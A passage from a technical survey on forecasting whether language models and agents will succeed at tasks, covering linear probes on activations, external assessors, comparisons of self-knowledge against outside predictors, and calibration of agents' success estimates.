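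Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may have separate signals of success. But the trivia probes did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic alone can't explain why they did poorly on GSM8K. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the models solved only 11 to 44 percent of them. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solves 93 percent when it can write out its working, so the six models were probably answering without any. That makes the result a weak guide to how probes perform on models that reason.

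Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained logistic probes on GSM8K itself and got AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.77, depending on the model. So the models' internal activity does contain a signal about success on word problems, but a probe trained on trivia misses it. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Orgad and colleagues, in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed across very different ones.

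In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass the tests. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a predictor that used only the length of the prompt.

### When the numbers don't carry over

Using a probe's output as a probability requires the right level as well as the right ranking, and the level transfers less well. Yang and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of their seven question sets and measured each probe's capability loss.

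The probes did well on questions like those they were trained on. On TriviaQA, their losses were 0.110 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.116 for Qwen3-8B and 0.103 for gpt-oss-20b, about as good as or better than those from agreement among 20 sampled answers. The probe beat always predicting the average in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, though often narrowly. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was better than the probe on five of the seven datasets, but the model may have worked out the answer before stating its confidence.

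The next table gives the losses of Olmo's probes on other material.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.319 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| Random confidence | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.294 | 0.257 |

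Olmo's probe trained on GSM8K had a loss of 0.60 on SimpleQA, about twice that of random guessing. Olmo solves 93 percent of GSM8K problems but only 2 percent of SimpleQA questions, and the probe evidently kept predicting a high success rate on the harder questions. Assigning a confidence of about 0.79 to every SimpleQA question would give the same loss. The same transfer gave a loss of 0.52 for Qwen3-8B and 0.86 for gpt-oss-20b.

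Similar success rates can also make transfer look better than it is. The GSM8K probe's loss of 0.050 on MATH-500 is about what always stating Olmo's average on MATH-500 would give. The AUROCs that Lugoloobi and colleagues report are better evidence that the ranking carries over within mathematics. Probes trained on MATH had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of seven model settings, but only 0.52 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

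Training a probe on more varied questions helps only partly. Yang and colleagues trained one probe on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. On each dataset, it did nearly as well as the probe trained on that dataset alone, and for some models it did better. On MMLU exam questions, which are unlike either dataset, it beat both single-dataset probes for gpt-oss-20b but did worse than both for Olmo and Qwen. A developer therefore needs some graded questions from every kind of work the probe will cover.

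### What the labels cost

Most of the work of training a probe is producing its labels. With 7,473 training questions and 100 answers to each, Yang and colleagues had to generate and grade almost 750,000 answers per model and dataset. Fitting the weights is trivial by comparison, and took Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

Ten answers per question were enough to train the probe. On TriviaQA, cutting the number from 100 to 10 raised Olmo's loss only from 0.110 to 0.112, and it lowered Qwen's from 0.116 to 0.108 and gpt-oss-20b's from 0.103 to 0.086. On GSM8K, no loss changed by more than 0.001. Ten answers give a noisy estimate of p for each question, but the errors tend to cancel when the probe is fitted to thousands of questions. So, as with measuring a class success rate, it is better to divide a fixed total number of answers among more questions,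 provided that new questions are easy to get.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A question can be hard for people and easy for a model, so a probe that detects difficulty may be detecting what is hard for people rather than for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two kinds of difficulty on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. They estimated human difficulty from students' results using item response theory, a statistical method that models each question's difficulty and each student's ability. They measured model difficulty by each model's success rate, over 50 answers for the Qwen models and five for gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the rank correlation between the predictions and each measure. The word-based predictor uses only which words a question contains.

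| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to predict from the activations than the model's own success rate is, but much of it can also be predicted from the wording. For every model, the probe's advantage over the word-based predictor is larger when the target is the model's own success rate.

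Ties also lower the correlations for success rates. Suppose a model always solves a share q of the questions and never solves the rest. Even a perfect ranking then has a rank correlation of only √(3q(1 − q)). By majority vote over five answers, gpt-oss-20b solved 60 percent of the AMC problems at low effort and 84 percent at high effort. With these shares as q, the maximum correlation would fall from 0.85 to 0.64. The measured correlations, 0.58 at low effort and 0.40 at high effort, are 68 and 63 percent of those maximums. This is an extreme case, because real success rates include values between 0 and 1, but it shows that much of the fall in the measured correlation could come from the lower maximum and not from the probe.

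At every level of effort, the probe nonetheless predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

### Why more reasoning might weaken a probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that more reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on MATH from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the average AUROC of the model's probes across MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

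| AUROC of linear probe | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

On MATH, where accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, the probe did not get worse. The largest drop is on AIME 2025, which has 30 questions. The model failed two of them at high effort, so the AUROC of 0.38 depends on where those two rank. The AMC result is much stronger evidence of a real decline because it comes from 2,975 test questions.

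Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes the relationship between the activations and the chance of success nonlinear. As evidence, they note that a small neural network, which can fit curves, had an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. But that network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, and its better average comes entirely from the same two AIME failures. It also had a rank correlation of only 0.11 when predicting success rates on the AMC problems, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

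The information may not exist yet when the question ends. A long chain of reasoning can introduce an error or correct an earlier one, and the activations at the end of the question can't reflect either. Researchers could test this by probing the same model at intervals during its reasoning. If AUROC climbs steadily, the outcome depends on what happens during the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) took one such reading, in a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Among answers that had not yet stated a result, a probe on the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.76. Testing this explanation would also require a reading from before the reasoning began.

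Another possible explanation is that a probe has fewer failures to learn from when the model does better. The AMC training set had 640 problems. If accuracy there was similar to that on the test set, it contained about 250 failures at low effort and 100 at high effort. MATH had 6,000 training problems, with nearly 500 failures even at high effort, which might be why its AUROC held up. Training the probes on equal numbers of failures at each level of effort would show how much this matters.

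The remaining failures may also be harder to predict, because more of them come from bad luck or a faulty reference answer. Five answers per problem are too few to distinguish bad luck from consistent failure. Sampling 50 or more and checking the reference answers would help separate these cases. The published results don't show which explanation is right, so it is safer to retest a probe at each level of effort when using it with a reasoning model.

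### Before and after an answer

A probe can also read activations after the model has written its answer, when it has more information. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared reading activations before and after the answer. Their method, Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal), trains a "companion", a separate four-layer network that reads the model's activations. They trained it on attempts saved while Qwen3-8B learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. One version read the end of the question and was trained to predict the share of right answers among eight attempts. Another read the finished response.

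| | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, mathematics | 0.785 | 0.884 |
| AUROC, factual questions | 0.650 | 0.725 |
| ECE, mathematics | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| ECE, factual questions | 0.268 | 0.104 |
| Time to an estimate, mathematics | 25–44 milliseconds | 58–230 seconds |

On the five mathematics sets, the early estimate arrived 1,500 to 5,300 times sooner. Almost all the difference is the time needed to write the answer, since the companion takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Ni and colleagues timed eight questions from each set, one at a time and without the software that normally speeds up generation, so the ratio would differ on a commercial server.

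The early version gives every answer to a question the same confidence, which limits its AUROC when the test is whether individual answers are right. If success rates follow the U-shaped curve that Wang fitted to real models, and the model is right half the time, knowing every question's success rate exactly would give an AUROC of about 0.91. The early version scored 0.785 on mathematics, so there is room to improve it without reading any answers. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the value of reading the answer, because they also had different training targets and the early one used approximate activations from saved versions of the model.

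Both companions were trained only on mathematics, so the factual questions test whether their estimates transfer to another subject. The early version still ranked the factual questions better than chance, but its ECE more than doubled. That error is too large for anyone who needs a literal probability, though the estimate could still help decide which questions should get more computation.

### What a probe shows about self-knowledge

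A working probe shows that a model's activations contain information related to its success, but not that the model uses this information or can report it. Part of the knowledge comes from the probe itself, because its weights are fitted to graded answers supplied by the developer. In experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, models' activations predicted success on trivia with an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for the confidence the models stated.

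Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and those researchers found that the probe gave these questions lower scores than the ones the models answered wrongly. However, the probe's training data counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the probe may have learned partly to recognize questions the model was about to decline. To show that a signal influences behaviour, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma 3 27B.

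The signal may also reflect something simpler than self-assessment, such as how famous the person in the question is. When Mistral 7B was asked for birth years, the highest-scoring correct answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne also got a high score, but the model's answer was off by ten years. A probe that responded mainly to fame would produce this pattern, and it would often be right, because models tend to know more about famous people. An outside observer could judge fame from the question, without access to the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that its probe beat a simple word-based classifier, but not every predictor that read the same visible text. Good predictions from activations are therefore not by themselves evidence of private knowledge.

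### Why outside users can't probe closed models

Every method in this section requires the model's activations. Anyone who runs an open model can save them, but companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text and sometimes token probabilities, so their customers can't use these methods. The published evidence therefore comes mostly from fairly small open models. The largest in these experiments was Llama 3.3 70B, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to proprietary or future frontier systems.

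The company that runs a closed model faces no such obstacle. It could train a probe and return the probe's estimate before the model starts work, so customers could cancel requests that were likely to fail. Customers could check the estimates against graded results from their own tasks, without needing the activations.

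## Whether a model knows its own abilities better than an outside predictor

Customers of closed models can't read activations, so they have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on a predictor outside the model. Many people expect the model to have the advantage, much as a person can feel that a name is on the tip of their tongue when nobody else can tell. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model has internal states that bear on whether it will succeed.
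2. Outsiders can't recover the information in those states.
3. The model's own estimate should therefore be the best one available.

The success of probes is good evidence for the first premise. Lugoloobi and colleagues call the difficulty that probes detect "model-specific" because it differs from human difficulty, but that difference doesn't establish the second premise. A problem that is easy for people and hard for one language model may be hard for other language models too, in which case a different model could recognize that it is hard.

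The conclusion also assumes that the model uses its internal information when it estimates its success rate. In the trivia results above, probes predicted success much better than the same models' stated confidence did. A model can therefore have private information and still predict its own success less accurately than an outside predictor that has none. To find out whether the information is private, researchers have to give the model and the outside predictor the same training.

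Untrained self-estimates do badly even compared with other untrained estimates. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked a model 20 times whether it would answer a question correctly and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. It compared this with the average of one yes-or-no judgement from each model in the study. The average predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal. Many of the same questions are hard for different models, and averaging across models reduces the noise in their individual judgements. A separate classifier that read text but not the model's answer matched or beat the model's own confidence on three of six benchmarks.

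### Assessors

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the assessor, a separate predictor trained on a system's test results, in *Training on the Test Set*. The assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), estimates the probability that system π gets result r on problem μ. They propose that every deployed AI system should come with one. Training a model on the test set normally ruins the test because the model can memorize the answers, but here only the assessor learns from the results.

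To build an assessor, a developer runs the model on a set of questions and grades its answers. The developer then fits a classifier that predicts the grade from numbers computed from each question, such as an embedding of its text, and sometimes from a description of the model. For a new question, the assessor needs only the text, so it can make a forecast without running the model.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, which may use activations computed from the question but not the model's output. They collected the results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 11,383 questions, and combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of classifier. None of the resulting 492 model-assessor pairs used activations.

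Most of the assessors did little or no better than chance, with AUROCs slightly above or below 0.5. Only a few came near 0.7. On a rescaled Brier score, where 0 is the score for always predicting the model's average success rate and 1 is perfect, the best assessor reached about 0.15. The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks they had not been trained on.

*PredictaBoard* scores a model and an assessor together, by the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. A model with lower average accuracy can score higher if its failures are easier to predict. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. A driver can plan around those failures, but not around the random failures of a car that is better overall. With an error limit of 20 percent, the best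 pairs could accept a good share of the exam questions, partly because the best model was right 75 percent of the time. The share fell sharply at a 10 percent limit, and below 5 percent it was nearly zero for every assessor.

People are not obviously better outside predictors. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly.

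### Predicting from demands instead of wording

Zhou and colleagues built a much more accurate assessor from the demand ratings described earlier. Its inputs are each question's ratings on the 18 demand scales and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one for each of 15 models on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks and compared it with two assessors that used the question's text, a random forest on word embeddings and LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success.

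The table gives AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. In the second column, the assessors had seen no questions from the tested task, and in the third, none from the tested benchmark.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (ECE 0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
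| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings had little advantage in ranking questions. On new benchmarks, they did much better than word embeddings, which ranked questions slightly worse than chance. The test design may explain some of that failure. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the training data, so an assessor that learned little beyond that average will predict a high success rate on the hard benchmark. Leaving out an easy one has the opposite effect. If AUROC is calculated over all the benchmarks together, these errors can push it below 0.5.

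The AUROC of 0.84 for demand ratings in the table is not directly comparable to *PredictaBoard*'s 0.7, because it was measured on a mixture of 20 benchmarks, where ranking questions is easier than within a single exam. GPT-4o got 98 percent of the questions right on one of these benchmarks and 27 percent on another, so an assessor that merely recognized the benchmark would rank many questions correctly. Even word embeddings reached 0.81 on this mixture.

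The assessor also did worse on the models most like those now in use. Its AUROC for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while its AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models sometimes answered even questions rated 5 or above correctly. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so an assessor for them would need to be trained on harder questions.

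Once the questions had been rated, training the demand-based assessor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning LLaMA took 300 hours on a graphics chip. But each new question also needs ratings, which GPT-4o supplied in this study. For a short question to a small model, producing the forecast could take more compute than producing the answer.

### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

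An ordinary assessor predicts the results of one model, so its user has to collect new grades whenever the model changes. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) tried to avoid most of that work by training a generic assessor on the results of older models. The assessor takes as input the features of a question and a model's record of right and wrong answers on about 100 fixed reference questions. To forecast a new model's results, the user runs the model on the reference questions and gives its record to the assessor.

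In the larger of two experiments, which used questions from 22 reasoning datasets, the assessor was trained on results from early OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and tested on four versions of GPT-4. When the test questions resembled the training questions, this generic assessor did nearly as well as assessors built for each GPT-4 version, which needed that version's results on 26,270 questions. Choosing the 100 reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. The assessor often did best when it was given the similarity between a new question and each reference question, which lets it predict success on questions like those the model got right.

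On unfamiliar kinds of question, all the assessors did worse, and some did little better than chance. In several of these tests, the generic assessor did worse than a simpler one that did not use the new model's results and treated all the older models as one. A hundred questions can therefore replace tens of thousands for assessing a new model, but only on familiar kinds of question.

### One model trained on the records of eight

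None of these assessors was compared with a model that had the same training and predicted its own success. Xiao, Patil and colleagues made that comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026) by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's results on the MMLU exam. When shown only the question, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and also at predicting Llama's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little private knowledge of whether their own answers are correct.

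Their headline figures only weakly support this. Llama's predictions of its own success were right 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were right 78.2 percent of the time. But Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. Two predictors that can't beat a constant forecast will look equal even if one of them has private information.

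When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. In judging these finished answers, general knowledge was more useful than having written them.

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. Each training example included the answering model's name, the question and the response. They compared this shared predictor with eight separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one model's answers. The shared predictor was better for all eight models, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. For Gemma3-27B, AUROC was 0.865 with the shared predictor and 0.811 with the separate one. The shared predictor had eight times as many training examples as each separate one,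 but the additional examples came from other models, so much of what it learned must apply across models.

The shared predictor also worked on Qwen3-32B, a model missing from its training data. Its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for the model's own confidence. Generalizing to new questions was harder. On TriviaQA, a shared predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers better than one trained on TriviaQA, but it had to be recalibrated on 5 percent of the dataset, or roughly 700 graded answers, to match the TriviaQA-trained predictor's ECE.

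The outside predictors in these comparisons were trained on graded records and the models' own confidences were not, so the results are stronger evidence that graded records help than that models lack self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input and found that the wording of the response contributed substantially to the predictions, so the results don't carry over directly to forecasts made before an answer exists.

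### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. On average, two of the three small models they tested (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will succeed, Llama will probably succeed too, so an outside predictor that probes Gemma's activations can predict Llama's results from Gemma's private information about itself.

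Their remedy is to compare the probes only where the models disagree. With Llama as the target and Gemma as the outsider, the test works as follows:

1. Have both models answer all the questions, and grade the answers.
2. Save both models' activations at the last token of each question.
3. Train two probes to predict Llama's grades, one from Llama's activations and one from Gemma's, using all the training questions.
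4. Among the test questions, keep only those that one model got right and the other got wrong.
5. Compare the two probes' AUROCs on those questions, without retraining them.

Retraining the probe would invalidate the test because Llama succeeds on the remaining questions exactly when Gemma fails. A retrained probe could therefore detect whether Gemma succeeds and predict the opposite for Llama.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On the disagreements, they did better than the outside probes in all nine combinations of target model and factual dataset, by about 5 percent. In mathematics, the outside probes did as well or better even on the disagreements. The overall pattern was the same with the larger Qwen-3-32B. The factual advantage first appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which Ashuach and colleagues take as a sign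 that the model is retrieving facts from memory. This is plausible, because which obscure facts a model has memorized depends on its training, while much of what makes a mathematics problem hard is visible in the problem.

So the second premise is partly true for factual recall, but the 5 percent is not the improvement a user should expect. The disagreement test is biased against the outside predictor. Suppose Gemma's activations perfectly revealed which questions Gemma gets right. A probe that relied on them would predict Llama's results well overall, because the two models usually get the same questions right, but it would be wrong on every disagreement and have an AUROC of 0 there. A probe with no information about Llama would score 0.5 on the same questions and look better. The measured gap therefore reflects both what Llama's activations reveal about Llama and the errors caused by what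 Gemma's activations reveal about Gemma. Either source implies that some model has private information, but the gap doesn't measure how useful that information is. A user also can't select the disagreements beforehand, because that requires graded answers from both models.

Each model got only one grade per question, so some of the disagreements between models may also come from chance and not from a difference in ability, and no probe could predict those. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and its success rates follow the U-shaped curve that Wang fitted. Two answers sampled from that model would get different grades on 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent, of questions, which is about as often as the different models disagreed here. Repeating the test with success rates estimated from many answers would separate chance from differences in ability.

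### Forecasting Kimi from outside

Experiments with SuffiCE, the method that trains a model to judge whether it has enough evidence to answer, provide a fairer comparison on newer models. Li, Shung and Stadie trained Kimi K2.6 to predict its own success rates, then trained three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to predict Kimi's rates without seeing its answers. All four models had the same targets and the same kind of training, and they made their predictions before Kimi answered.

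The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat Kimi's own Brier score on all three datasets: emergency admissions, medical exam questions and questions that require a chain of facts. On the last two, its confidence also followed changes in the evidence at least as well as Kimi's. The 4-billion-parameter model fell well short, so an outside predictor has to be capable enough to understand the question.

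The large Qwen model's forecasts for Kimi were probably not just estimates of its own success. On the chains of facts, Kimi succeeded 43 percent of the time and Qwen 31 percent, so accurate estimates of Qwen's success would have been 12 points too low for Kimi on average.

This result is strong evidence that an outside predictor can replace the model's own estimate in some kinds of work. However, these tasks favor an outside predictor because much of the variation in success comes from missing evidence, such as a biopsy, which any good reader can notice. Obscure factual questions with no missing evidence would be a harder test, and Ashuach and colleagues found private information on such questions. The test sets are also small, with 60 to 80 underlying problems each.

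### Who can build each predictor, and what happens when the model changes

Customers who can't see a closed model's activations can run an open model on the same questions and train a probe on its activations to predict the closed model's grades. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, on mathematics and, for two of the three models, on ordinary mixes of factual questions, such outside probes did about as well as probes trained on the target model's own activations. The tested models were all open and fairly small, so customers should test the approach on their closed model before relying on it.

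| Predictor | What the builder needs | After the model is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Access to the model | Works at once, but needs new recalibration |
| Probe on the model's own activations | Its activations and graded answers | Save new activations, grade new answers and refit |
| Probe on an open model's activations | Graded answers from the target | Grade new answers and refit |
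| Assessor for one model | Graded answers from the target | Grade new answers and refit |
| Generic assessor | Graded answers from many earlier models | Grade the new model on about 100 reference questions |

A company that uses one model for consistent tasks can build an assessor from the answers it already grades. A generic assessor suits an organization that tests many models, such as an evaluator or a service that sells access to several. The provider of a closed model can build either kind of assessor or a probe on the model's activations, and it gains the most from the probe if its customers ask mainly for obscure facts.

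Customers who have no graded answers from a model can ask a second model to forecast the first one's chance of success. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) prompts a model to estimate its own chance of success from 0 to 100 and tells it not to solve the problem. For an outside forecast, the paper replaces "you" in the prompt with the name of the model that would do the work. These estimates still need to be checked against results before anyone treats them as probabilities.

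An assessor keeps forecasting the old model's success rate after a provider replaces the model. If a new version raises the success rate on legal queries from 60 to 80 percent, the assessor still forecasts about 60, and the company keeps sending away work that the model could now do. If the new version is worse, more mistakes get through. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo point out that some providers retire old versions when they release new ones, so a customer may have no choice about when this happens. A company that keeps a fixed set of reference questions with known answers can test the new version on a random hundred of them. This estimates the new version's average success rate on the set with a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is enough to reveal a large change before anyone refits the assessor.

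A model can also use a record of its past results, with no extra training. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict the score a judge model would give their answer. Given only the question, small models usually did no better than random guessing and reasoning models often did better, though results varied widely between datasets. The researchers therefore added a "report card" to the prompt, listing the model's most common score on each dataset. The card is in effect a rough success rate for each class of question, and a new version of the model needs only a new card.

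## Predicting success on long tasks carried out by agents

The forecasts described so far mostly concern a single answer. An agent may work for dozens of steps before it produces anything to grade, so a failed run wastes more computing than a failed answer. But the run also produces evidence that can change the forecast while the agent is still working.

### The chance that the whole task succeeds

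Kaddour and colleagues adapt P(IK), the probability that "I know", to agents. They call the new quantity P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(the agent succeeds at the task | the information available so far)

Before a run, a predictor of success can use only the task description and the existing files. During the run, it can also use everything the agent has done so far and the results it got back. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, sets the same target for every step, which is the probability that the run will succeed given the information available at that step. This probability starts at p, the agent's success rate on the task, and should be close to 0 or 1 by the end.

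Some training methods instead reward an agent when its confidence matches the correctness of its current step. Hathidara objects that a long task has many valid routes, so it is often unclear what would make a step correct. An agent looking for a mug may open an empty cupboard, which is neither a mistake nor progress. Even if a grader could judge every step, step accuracy would not determine the task's success rate. If a task has 50 steps and the agent has a 98 percent chance of getting each one right, it succeeds 36 percent of the time when a single mistake ruins the work, but could succeed nearly always if it can fix its mistakes.

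The definition also lets us check calibration without grading any runs. As new evidence arrives during the work, calibrated estimates should rise on some runs and fall on others, but their average over all runs should stay equal to the share of runs that succeed. If the average drifts up or down, the estimates are miscalibrated at some stage.

### Forecasts made before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each task without solving it, and switched off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve it first. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank the tasks better, but the GPT and Llama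 models showed no such trend. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now several generations old.

Later models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested one large open model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model estimated its success rate from the task description alone, then made 32 attempts at every task, enough to measure the actual rate fairly well.

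| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, success rate | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| TBLite, overestimate | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rate | 62.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, overestimate | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success on one task, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks, overestimated its success on TBLite by less than Qwen did, mostly because it solved more tasks. Its average forecast was only about three points lower than Qwen's.

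GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, 0.21. A constant forecast of its average success rate would have scored 0.20 against individual attempts. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, compared with about 0.25 for a constant forecast.

The small models were also worse at recognizing success afterwards. Given 32 attempts by Qwen at each TBLite task, GLM-5.2 picked a successful one 65 percent of the time, Tmax-9B 55 percent and Qwen 54 percent. Random picks would have been successful 42 percent of the time, and perfect picks 85 percent.

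An outside predictor can also forecast an agent's success before a run. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates the agent's ability and the task's difficulty and combines them in a logistic formula. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method reached an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Kaddour and colleagues found much lower AUROCs, from 0.53 to 0.64, for agents' own forecasts, but they used harder tasks and scored each agent separately.

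### Nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. Half the contracts were for tasks that all the original models had solved, and half were for tasks that all of them had failed. Two models released later got an adjusted set. Earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the prompt so the models could learn from them.

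If a model accepts a fraction a of the solvable tasks and a fraction b of the others, its expected profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars. A model that accepts every task, or a random half of them, earns nothing on average. One that accepts 70 percent of the solvable tasks and 30 percent of the others earns an average of 20 cents per contract, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not. It could rank the tasks to some extent from the start but could not profit from this while it accepted too many. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50 percent to the end. The tasks were chosen for their extreme success rates, which probably made them easier to tell apart than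 ordinary tasks, many of which have success rates between 0 and 1.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally, given inflated estimates. They grouped the contracts by the model's winnings so far, w, and found the confidence threshold q that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fitted these thresholds. They then calculated how much value, u, each model placed on its winnings. At the threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

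q × u(w + 1) + (1 − q) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

With a threshold of 0.7, losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues also count it as evidence of rationality that u always rose with winnings, but the formula guarantees this. It can be rewritten as

q × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − q) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

so if one extra dollar has positive value, every extra dollar does, for any threshold between 0 and 1.

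The evidence therefore depends on how well the thresholds fit the models' decisions. That test is lenient, because a low threshold will fit any model that accepts almost every task, whatever its confidences are. The models also gave their probability and decision in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to agree. The decisions do seem to follow the stated probabilities, but correcting the probabilities might not be enough to improve the decisions. If a model succeeds on only half of the tasks it rates at 0.7, a threshold of 0.7 is sensible and need not reflect risk aversion. Lowering the estimates without lowering the threshold would then make the model decline too many tasks.

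### Estimates during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Final estimates ranked the tasks significantly better than first estimates for just four of the ten models.

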